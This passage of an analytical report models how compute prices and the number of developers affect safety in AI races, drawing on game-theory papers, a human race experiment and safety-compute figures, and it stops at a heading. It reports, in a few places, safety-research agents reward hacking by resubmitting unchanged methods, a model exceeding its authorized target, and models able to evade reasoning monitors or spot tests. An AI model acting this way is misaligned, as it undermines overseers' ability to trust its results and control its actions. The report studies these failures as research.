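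The model doesn't include compute prices, but a higher price for one state would slow its progress. Between friendly states, the resulting gap might reduce risk. Between hostile states, a modest gap could leave the laggard close enough to gamble, while a very large one could lead it to give up. The same price rise could therefore raise or lower risk, depending on how hostile the states are and how far apart they already were.

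A laggard's haste also does less harm if only the most advanced system is dangerous, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. In their pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always develops at full speed, while the leader may pause until safety research or its rival catches up. The laggard adds no risk until it reaches the frontier. If the firms' risks were independent, the laggard's corner-cutting would be dangerous from the start.

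When one of three or more laboratories slows down, the others may slow down or speed up. In Gan's race model, a laboratory that slows down gives its rivals a better chance of winning. If N laboratories are nearly level, the rivals slow down too when the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each laboratory keeps even without winning. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. This multiple is 0 for two laboratories, 3 for three and 8 for four.

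Rivals respond in these different ways because each compares the gain from extra speed with what it already expects to earn. If the prize is large, a better chance of winning greatly raises a laboratory's expected earnings, so a further gain matters less to it. If the prize is small, the better chance mainly brings the laboratory's odds closer to even, where extra speed changes them most. Gan studied voluntary restraint, but rivals would face the same choice if expensive chips forced one laboratory to slow down.

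### An experiment on falling behind

All these predictions depend on how a developer reacts to its rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studies such reactions in people. The study recruited 471 participants online. 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338.

Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points, 2.4 against a rival who chose Safe and 2 against one who chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

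At the end of the race, a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who lost the race faced no such risk.

At the higher risks, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect to do worse than two who always chose Safe. By the paper's formulas, always choosing Safe would earn each player an expected 59 points, while always choosing Unsafe would earn each 61 at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60%, and 7 at 90%.

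Participants nevertheless chose Unsafe often in all three groups:

| Maximum risk | Participants | Average share of Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the data didn't support it. They added the 10% group later. According to one figure caption, Unsafe play was higher at 60% and 90% than at 10%, but the averages show the reverse. Participants' general taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, didn't predict their choices in the race.

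The rival's last move predicted a participant's choice much better. After a rival chose Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high as after a rival chose Safe. The association was positive in every version of the main analysis. It was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in a separate regression of a type that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance.

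The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much more fragile. In one version of the analysis, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by 26%, with a p-value of 0.048. The p-value rose to 0.11 without an adjustment for the player's first move. After a round in which both had chosen Unsafe, each step of lead instead raised the odds by an estimated 23% or so. In a simpler version without these distinctions, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

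The effect of a lead is hard to isolate, partly because Unsafe moves create leads. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. A player may be ahead because they habitually choose Unsafe, and that habit can hide any calming effect of the lead. The reanalysis also found that the rival's last move was the most important of five predictors.

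Pham and colleagues then had language models play the same game and versions with three to five players. The effect of position in the race varied with the model and the instructions. In the larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33% of decisions when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When a prompt described its company's executive as willing to take large risks, it chose Unsafe in 50% of decisions when it was last and 63% when it was leading or tied.

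### From the laboratory to firms and states

The finding about rivals' moves fits a common concern about real companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. It describes a similar trade-off for countries that think others are taking fewer precautions. If companies imitate each other as the participants did, a discount that leads one to cut corners could make its rivals less careful too.

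But the experiment leaves out several things that matter in a dangerous race. A setback hurts only the player who caused it, so nobody has to weigh harm to a rival or to the public. Only winners face the risk, which gives players a reason to stay slightly behind. At a maximum risk of 90%, the paper's theoretical model predicts that players will start with Safe and then copy their rival, partly because a player who does this against an Unsafe rival loses by half a step and so avoids the setback. The stakes are also only a few pounds, and the players lack the boards, regulators, reputations and years to plan that companies and states have.

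Safety never helps a player win the game, either. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment* that real competition has rewarded safety, because the pressure to release new models has given companies a strong incentive to build better alignment tools. One such tool is Petri, an automated auditor that tries to provoke deception and other misbehaviour in a model. If Rinehart is right, a company that is behind might try to catch up partly by making its system more reliable. The race would then have a low or negative θ, meaning that being behind gives a company less reason to cut corners. However, tools built to make products dependable may do less to prevent a rare disaster.

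The experiment's most important limitation for studying prices is that both players had the same options at the same cost. Participants fell behind because of the moves the two players had made, not because they paid more for compute. A direct test would give one randomly chosen player in each pair longer steps from the start. Comparing the rivals of these players with players in evenly matched pairs would show whether a price gap makes the player who is behind reckless. Varying the length of the steps would show how large the gap must be before that player gives up.

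## How cheaper compute changes the number of developers in the race

A general fall in the price of compute can bring in developers that couldn't afford to compete before. To study this, a model needs an extra first stage in which each potential developer decides whether to pay a fixed cost to join the race.

### How many developers a race can support

In the contest for a fixed prize with no disasters, each of n developers expects to win V/n. With β = 0.5 it spends V(n − 1)/(2n²) on compute, whatever the price. Its expected gain before the entry cost is therefore

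V/n − V(n − 1)/(2n²) = V(n + 1)/(2n²).

For a prize of $100 billion, this gives:

| Developers | Expected gain of each, before the entry cost |
|---|---|
| 2 | $37.5 billion |
| 3 | $22.2 billion |
| 4 | $15.6 billion |
| 5 | $12.0 billion |
| 6 | $9.7 billion |

Developers keep joining the race as long as the gain from joining covers the entry cost. Cutting that cost from $20 billion to $10 billion raises the number of developers from three to five.

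Much of the entry cost is compute, because a newcomer has to run many experiments and train several systems before it has any chance of winning the prize. Suppose this takes 5 billion chip-hours. At $4 per chip-hour the entry cost is $20 billion, and at $2 it is $10 billion, so halving the price raises the number of developers from three to five. If compute is only half of the original $20 billion and the rest pays for researchers and data, halving the price lowers the entry cost to $15 billion and the race supports four developers.

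Existing developers benefit less from cheaper compute when it brings in newcomers. Each developer spends $11.1 billion on the contest itself when there are three developers and $8 billion when there are five. When halving the price raises the number from three to five, each existing developer therefore buys only 44% more compute instead of twice as much, and its system performs 20% better instead of 41%.

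A high price for compute doesn't always keep developers out. If the prize doubles and the price of compute doubles with it because the supply of chips is fixed, the expected gain and the entry cost both double, and the race still supports three developers. The high rents of 2026 may therefore have deterred fewer newcomers than a similar rise in suppliers' costs would have.

### How leaders can raise the entry cost

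The 5 billion chip-hours a newcomer needs can rise when compute gets cheaper. Its system must be good enough to compete with the leaders' systems, and the leaders buy more compute when the price falls. If the price halves but the newcomer now needs 10 billion chip-hours, the entry cost is $20 billion again and nobody joins.

Training a leading AI system has become more expensive, even as matching an older one has become much cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. But GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly cost up to $100 million, about 20 times as much as GPT-3.

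Leaders could also deliberately raise the barrier to entry by buying more compute. Suppose the price has fallen to $2, and three developers in the race can sign contracts for compute before anyone else decides whether to join. If they ignored the threat of entry, each would buy 5.6 billion chip-hours, and a fourth developer would expect to gain $14.1 billion by joining, more than the $10 billion entry cost. If each buys 9.3 billion chip-hours instead, the fourth developer's expected gain falls just below $10 billion and it stays out.

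This costs each of the three $18.6 billion and leaves it with an expected gain of $14.7 billion, compared with $12 billion in a race of five. None of them would do better by buying less, because a fourth developer would then join. The purchases deter a fourth developer only if the three can't cancel or sublet the compute afterwards. Buying this much also makes the race faster, since each of the three ends up with a system 52% more capable than those in a race of five. Anthropic's huge long-term commitments could similarly deter newcomers, although expected customer demand is reason enough to sign them.

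### Joining a dangerous race

Staying out of a dangerous race doesn't protect a developer from a disaster, so its decision to join depends on how much risk it would add.

In the earlier worked case with θ = 0.5, suppose only the winner can cause a disaster, which costs everyone $100 billion, outsiders included. Two developers are already racing. A third would have to pay $20 billion to join, but joining is worth only $10.5 billion to it, so it stays out. If the price of compute halves, joining costs $10 billion and is worth $11.5 billion, so the third developer joins. A fourth stays out because joining would be worth only $7.9 billion to it.

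| Price of compute | Developers | Total safety σ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 77.2% |
| Half | 2 | 79.2% |
| Half | 3 | 76.6% |

Cheaper compute would have made this race 2 points safer if only the original two developers were competing. With the newcomer, it makes the race slightly less safe, because each developer faces more competition and has less of the prize to protect.

The loss can be far larger if every developer can cause a disaster. If each has an 80% chance of not causing one, a third developer lowers the chance of avoiding disaster altogether from 64% to 51%. This risk should also make the newcomer hesitate. Its one-in-three chance of the prize is worth $17.1 billion after allowing for disasters, but the risk it adds costs it $12.8 billion, leaving $4.3 billion before it pays for compute. A developer that believed these figures would probably stay out. Cheaper compute would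 mostly attract developers that doubt the danger or expect others to bear the harm.

### The critical number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study how the number of firms affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive work. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

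Giving every firm more resources lowers the risk of disaster if there are fewer firms than the critical number, and raises it if there are more. Each firm's expected value from achieving AGI is positive below that same number and negative above it, but firms race even when it is negative.

It isn't obvious why the two changes should coincide, but a small example has the same property. Suppose a firm puts a share f of its resources R into speed and the rest into safety. It reaches AGI at a rate of f × R per year, and if it gets there first, the probability of disaster is f. Otherwise it wins $100 billion. A disaster costs every firm D times the prize, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. In equilibrium, the critical number of firms is

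2 + 1/D.

If a disaster costs each firm $50 billion, D is 0.5 and the critical number is four. The table shows the effect of doubling every firm's R from 0.2 to 0.4.

| Firms | Each firm's expected payoff at R = 0.2 | Risk of disaster on arrival | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $11.0 billion | 29.7% → 28.3% | 8.4 → 4.4 years |
| 4 | 0 | 33.3% → 33.3% | 3.8 → 1.9 years |
| 8 | −$8.6 billion | 36.2% → 36.5% | 1.7 → 0.9 years |

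More resources end the race sooner. With two firms, each expects to gain when the race ends, so an earlier end makes its position more valuable and gives it less reason to take risks to finish first. With eight firms, each expects to lose, so an earlier end makes its position worse. Winning then matters more, and each firm shifts resources to speed. With four firms, the expected payoff is zero, so the timing makes no difference.

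Still, none of the eight firms wants to leave the race. If one left and the other seven carried on as before, its expected loss would grow from $8.6 billion to $15.1 billion, because it would face almost the same danger with no chance of winning the prize. UChicago Harris notes that this may help explain why some AI leaders ask for stronger regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that slowed every firm could help one that would lose more by leaving on its own.

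*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody, because in its model the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. The cancellation is plausible if disaster is equally likely whoever wins. In the example above, by contrast, a firm's own safety work changes the risk, so a larger loss makes it more careful.

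If firms keep their spending constant, halving the price of compute doubles R. With two firms, that lowers the risk from 29.7% to 28.3%. But if the lower price also attracts two more firms with the same resources, the risk rises to 33.3%, because the new firms add more risk than the extra resources remove. This example assumes that risk depends on the share of resources a firm gives to safety. If it depended on the amount, doubling R could reduce the risk more.

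### Whether each new laboratory adds its own hazard

In Gan's takeoff model, each new laboratory brings its own compute instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. With two laboratories, each puts 11% of its compute into capability research, the takeoff lasts 27.7 months and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. With three, the research share is 50% and the probability is 75%. With four, the share is 95%, the takeoff lasts 14.6 months and the probability is 81%. Adding a fifth laboratory doesn't change these results, because the remaining 5% of compute is reserved for safety.

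The probability rises because each laboratory takes into account a smaller part of the hazard it creates and has one more rival from which it can win the prize. The new laboratory's own systems don't contribute to the increase, because Gan divides a fixed amount of hazard among the laboratories. At any given research share, five laboratories are therefore no more dangerous than two.

Gan also considers the opposite assumption, that each laboratory carries the same hazard regardless of how many others are racing. A laboratory then takes the same part of its hazard into account whatever the size of the race. With more than three laboratories, the incentive to race also weakens, because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize, and what it keeps without winning makes up more of its expected payoff. The right-hand half of the table shows the results of Gan's equations for this case.

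| Laboratories | Research share, fixed total hazard | Probability of catastrophe | Research share, own hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% | 34% | 55% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | 44% | 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% | 34% | 87% |

Under the second assumption, five laboratories race no harder than two but are much more dangerous, only because there are more of them. A limit on the number of laboratories would address that problem directly, while a rule that made each one slow down would miss part of it.

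The truth probably lies between the two assumptions. If laboratories use similar methods, the same flaw may cause all of them to fail, so another laboratory adds little risk. It adds more if the laboratories' methods differ or if the newcomer is less careful. Both versions also assume that every laboratory has the same compute, but developers that enter because compute is cheaper are likely to be smaller than the leaders.

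### Wider access and better leading systems

Pilz and colleagues examine how cheaper compute affects developers with very different budgets. In their model, a system's performance depends on how much its developer invests, and both cheaper hardware and more efficient algorithms raise the performance that a given investment buys. This progress lets more developers afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and gives a developer that keeps spending the same amount a better system (the performance effect).

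Suppose a leader spends $10 billion on compute, a follower spends $1 billion, and performance is proportional to the square root of compute. The leader's system then performs 3.2 times as well as the follower's, whatever the price of compute. If the price halves, both systems improve by 41%. If it falls by 90%, the follower can build what only the leader could build before, but the leader's new system is better by the same factor as before, so the follower is no closer to winning.

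The follower's lag depends on how fast compute gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for an image recognition task every nine months. At these rates, better hardware alone would take 6.6 years to make up for a tenfold difference in spending, while better hardware and algorithms together would take about 22 months. At the combined rate, the lag grows by six and a half months if the leader doubles its spending and the follower's stays the same.

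Leaders have increased their spending faster than others, and they keep many of their algorithmic advances secret. Followers can catch up if better performance stops being useful, as happened with software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. But in trading or law, a leader may profit a lot from being even slightly better than an opponent.

Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the systems of the largest investors and then spread to other developers. The lag gives the leading developer and governments time to find the danger and prepare defences, for example by using the leader's system to repair software before others can use weaker systems to attack it. The lag helps less where attack is easier than defence, as may be true of biological weapons.

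### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models give a rough measure of the lag, since many of their developers have much smaller budgets than the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long they took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models since January 2026 lagged by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index; its earlier estimate was three months.

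The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, that open models lagged by four to six months where the test questions were public, but by eight to ten months where they were private. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the shorter figures probably understate the lag. All these comparisons also use only released models, so they miss any lead a laboratory has in unreleased systems.

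A lag of months can mean only a small difference in performance. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and three other leading closed models each scored 53.

Cheaper compute alone can't explain such a short lag. At the combined pace of progress that Pilz and colleagues cite, a follower four months behind would need about two-thirds of the leader's budget. But Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says open laboratories have far smaller budgets and usually lag by six to 18 months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could stay within four months of the leader only if the cost of a given level of performance halved about every five weeks. Followers must also be learning from the leaders, through published research, staff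 who change companies, or training on the outputs of better models. A higher price of compute would do little to stop this.

A developer can also enter the race without enough compute to serve its customers, as Moonshot did. It stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its capacity (Krywko, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026). It still planned to release the model's weights, which would let other companies run K3 on their own chips. Releasing weights reduces both the compute a newcomer must pay for and the revenue it can earn. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability.

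Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't take them back, and anyone who can rent enough chips can run the model. Someone who misuses it adds to the danger without joining the race to build a better one. The cost of misuse then depends on the price of running a model, which is far below the price of training one. According to an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

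## Whether safety gains from compute as fast as performance does

Cheaper compute can draw new developers into a race. For those already in it, the effect on safety depends on whether θ is above or below α/β. Nobody has measured θ, α or β for advanced AI. The worked cases set α and β to 0.5, which is an illustrative value from Jensen and colleagues, not an estimate.

### Scaling laws and the advantage that wins a race

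Researchers know most about β, because AI developers routinely train models of different sizes and compare them. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its average prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, roughly following a power law. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws, and Jensen and colleagues based their performance equation on them. Developers also have to add data to use the extra compute efficiently.

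In the model, performance matters only through the chance of winning, so β measures how much a developer's odds improve with extra compute. It need not equal the exponent relating compute to prediction error, which is 0.05 if a tenfold increase in compute cuts error by 11%. The table shows the chance of beating a single rival.

| β | Chance of winning with twice the rival's performance compute | With ten times as much |
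|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 90.9% |

A small fall in prediction error could greatly improve a developer's odds of winning. If it lets a system finish a day-long job that it used to fail halfway through, many customers may switch to it. But a market advantage can be hard to keep without continued improvement. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier.

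The right value of β may also depend on the prize. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimizing AI research benchmarks, from broad capabilities useful across the economy. If compute improves narrow capabilities faster, β is higher in a race to automate AI research than in a race to sell the most useful product.

It is also unclear which compute to count. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but GPT-5 probably took more in total once experiments are included. Comparing only the final runs could therefore understate how much compute matters. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Better algorithms complicate the comparison further. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach the prediction error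 of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Researchers don't need to estimate β separately to find the direction of the price effect, however. The condition θ > α/β is the same as θβ > α, where θβ is the percentage by which s falls when a developer uses 1% more compute for performance and no more for safety. If researchers measured performance on a different scale, such as the square of the old one, β would double and θ would halve, leaving θβ unchanged. They could therefore compare how the two kinds of compute affect safety without knowing how performance affects who wins the race.

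### What compute buys in safety research

Jensen and colleagues drew their evidence on α from two papers, Askell and colleagues (2021) and Bai and colleagues (2022). Both studied language models that predate ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Developers today also worry about what a model might do while working on its own for hours.

More recent evidence comes from AI agents that do safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and jailbreaks (tricking a model into helping with something harmful). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on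 one H200 chip, got its scores on three to five safety benchmarks and tried again. It could also read the other agents' results.

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced safety researchers had proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their ideas, which gave the agents a large advantage.

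The search was also cheap. At about $4 an hour each, five agents cost at most $960 over 48 hours. They produced roughly 150 scored methods per failure. Training for those methods would take about 75 hours on an H200 and cost $340 at the early-September rent. Even with evaluation costs added, doubling the price of compute would hardly discourage a large developer from this kind of work.

α depends on how much more safety a larger search would produce, so it can be low even when a search costs little. Suppose a search cuts a model's failure rate from 40% to 20%, which makes the odds of no failure 4 to 1. If a search with twice the compute cuts the rate to 18%, the odds rise to 4.56 to 1, and α is about 0.19. Chen and colleagues show that scores rise during each search but don't estimate an exponent like α.

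Some of the climb could be luck. If 150 equally good methods each get a score with a typical random error of two points, the best score will be about five points too high. Trying more methods makes this bias larger, so a search can seem to benefit from compute even when α is zero. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those 39 the agent had exploited the noise by resubmitting an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score. Scores on the unseen benchmarks are therefore better evidence of real progress than the scores the agents were trying to raise.

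Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The winning one used only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65% on simulated conversations, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic's full training also has to deal with problems outside the ten that Chen and colleagues measured, so these results may not mean that the last few points require far more work, which would imply a low α.

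Half-hour experiments can't reveal failures that appear only when a system works for days. If each test took two days instead of half an hour, five agents, each testing one method at a time, would need 60 days to try 150 methods. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to get feedback on.

### Choosing between ideas without a test

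The agents could use benchmarks to find their best ideas, but much safety research has no benchmark. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge research proposals before anyone carries them out. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose ratings were confident and at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

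The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would reach 77%. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of models isn't very reliable. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models at general agentic work, so being good at such work evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement about which safety research is worth doing.

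Poor judgement can limit α. Suppose agents write many proposals and a developer can pursue only one. If the judge is no better than chance, the chosen proposal will be of average quality however many the agents write, so using more compute to write more of them achieves nothing. Human researchers could choose instead, but cheaper chips don't give them more time to review proposals.

*SoundnessBench* (2026), which covers AI research more widely, found that with a standard prompt, the older open model Llama 3.3 70B identified only 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered weak. A stricter prompt raised this to 55.6%, but the model also rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals.

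*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research may contain serious errors that neither humans nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage it. Such errors could lead a developer to release a dangerous system, believing it to be safe. Jensen and colleagues model a similar case, in which a developer overestimates the productivity of safety research and so buys too little of it.

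### Whether more capable systems are harder to make safe

Developers rarely improve performance without changing anything else, so θ is hard to estimate from their published results. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards in its released version, did so 48% of the time, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test in response to a specific incident, so it may have trained Astra with similar situations in mind.

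Even a broad improvement in safety wouldn't show that θ is negative. Suppose a new model performs 50% better than the old one and its s is 20% higher. If the developer used no more safety compute and no better methods, θ is −0.45. But if it doubled safety compute and α is 0.5, the extra compute alone should have raised s by 41%. Since s rose by only 20%, better performance made the system harder to make safe, and θ is about 0.4.

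A model can be better behaved than its predecessor and still be harder to check. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. It also reports that models of this class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told them to try. Newer models also more often suspect that they are being tested, so good test results are weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

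According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's research institute warned that the occasional misalignment seen in current models could become more common and harder to understand as AI systems build their successors. This is a forecast about future systems, so it can't be used to calculate θ today.

Whether safety keeps up also depends on where the extra performance comes from. Jensen and colleagues distinguish investing in a better system from deciding to use it more widely. Better software may make a self-driving car both more useful and safer, but letting a motorway-only car drive in cities makes it more useful and harder to keep safe. An AI developer makes a similar decision when it lets a model act for longer without supervision.

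For failures that customers notice, such as an agent ignoring instructions, θ may well be low or even negative. But a disaster may come from rare or hidden failures, where better performance probably makes safety harder to achieve and verify. So a falling rate of ordinary misbehaviour isn't good evidence that θ is below α/β.

### How developers divide their compute

OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of its compute to safety over four years shows how hard it is to find out how much a developer actually devotes. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company's Superalignment team, set up to do the work, never received anything close to that. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after the promise. According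 to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI says it promised the compute to AI safety in general, not to that team.

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or most of it at the end. The promise covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's compute has grown so fast that a fixed amount soon becomes a small share of the total. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026. A fifth of what it spent on compute in 2024 would be less than 3% of that.

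The 2024 figure comes from a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on running models and $3 billion on training. The documents also showed $1 billion for research compute, spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of actual research spending in 2024 and puts research and development at 74% of the total. Assuming three years would raise this to 77%. Neither calculation separates safety from other research.

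Gan's paper on allocation notes that Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, using best-effort labels. In the worked cases, safety received around 70% of spending. With the first worked case's θ of 0.5 and d of 1, a developer in the model would choose a 6% share either if α equals β and its chance of causing a disaster is only 1%, or if α is about a fiftieth of β and that chance is 20%. Cheaper compute makes the race safer in the first situation and more dangerous in the second, so the 6% share alone doesn't show which effect it would have.

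### Where extra safety compute could come from

The 5% of compute that safety receives at the start of Gan's model is 9% of all research compute, somewhat more than Anthropic's 6%.

Suppose a regulator moves about ten percentage points of the laboratory's compute from customers to safety, which raises safety's share to 14.8%. Gan assumes that the value of customer services grows with the square root of compute, so customers lose about 11.5% of that value during the takeoff. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. For the same loss to customers, it falls to 51% if the laboratory instead puts more than a third of its compute into safety at the start and gradually reduces this to 5% by the middle of the capability scale. Customers give up less this way because the laboratory has fewer chips early on, and what it learns early reduces the danger at every later stage.

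Moving compute to safety research reduces risk more when it comes from capability research, because the delay also gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But customers then wait longer for the finished system and for the chips that would be freed once it is complete. When safety's share of compute is near 14.8%, each percentage point taken from capability research delays completion by 0.11 months.

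Gan calculates that once capability research takes more than 64% of compute, it becomes the cheaper source of extra compute for safety, however many of the freed chips customers could use. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan therefore concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73% also includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

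These results depend on Gan's assumptions about the returns to safety compute. The half of safety learning that needs dedicated compute grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning overall by 21%. Gan also tried making that half depend on the amount of safety compute instead of the share. Safety research then sped up as the laboratory's stock of chips grew, and the probability of catastrophe at the original shares was 59% instead of 75%.

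| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research and development share, 2024 | 74% of compute spending | Epoch AI's estimate from reported investor documents |
| Anthropic's safety share, one week of 2026 | About 6% of research compute | Measured by Anthropic with best-effort labels |
| Anthropic's paying customers, first half of 2026 | At most 27% of compute spending | Bound from financial statements |
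| Gan's starting division | 50% capability, 5% safety, 45% customers | Assumed |
| Gan's returns to safety compute | 21% faster learning when the share doubles | Assumed |
| α and β in the worked cases | 0.5 each | Assumed |
| θ in the main worked cases | 0.5 and 1.5 | Assumed |

### An experiment to estimate all three

Better data from developers would help show whether safety gains from compute as fast as performance does. Gan calls for data on research compute, customer use, progress in capability and how quickly safety work reduces assessed risk. Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running models. But if a developer always increases compute for safety and compute for performance together, researchers can't separate their effects even with perfect data.

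An experiment could vary compute for performance and compute for safety independently. A laboratory would build four versions of a model with the same algorithms, one for each combination of one or two units of compute for performance and one or two for safety. It would then run all four through the same hidden safety tests, including long tasks in which the model acts on its own. The failure rates below are invented. Because the odds of no disaster can't be observed, s here is the odds of passing a test.

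| Performance compute | Safety compute | Failure rate | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0% | 19.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.8% | 25.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 6.0% | 15.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.6% | 20.9 |

Doubling safety compute raises s by 33%, so α is 0.41. Doubling performance compute lowers s by 18%, so θβ is 0.28. To find β, the laboratory could let customers choose between the two versions that differ only in performance compute. If 58% prefer the more capable one, β is 0.47. Then θ is about 0.6 and α/β is about 0.9, so cheaper compute would make identical developers safer.

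The last row tests the assumption of constant exponents, under which the other three rows imply a rate of 4.6%. A clearly higher rate would mean that safety compute reduces failures less in the more capable model. Comparing the first and last rows also shows directly whether doubling both kinds of compute improves safety. The laboratory would need about 20,000 independent tests of each version to distinguish 4.6% from 5.0% with reasonable confidence, and many more if failures were rarer.

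An experiment that only made a training run larger would not measure the effect of the compute that developers use to find better methods. The laboratory could instead assign random chip budgets to teams of AI agents like those in Chen and colleagues' study, with some teams working on safety and others on performance. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether θ rises with capability. The laboratory could not test the future models that the race is about, because it could only use models up to the size it can already build.

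## Taxes, chip controls and building limits that make compute dearer

Governments can't tell in advance whether more expensive compute would make the race safer, because nobody has measured θ, α and β. When they raise its price, it is usually for other reasons, such as to collect revenue, hold down residents' electricity bills or compete with a military rival. A tax or a building limit can raise the price for every developer, while an export control raises it for one side.

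### Taxes on compute

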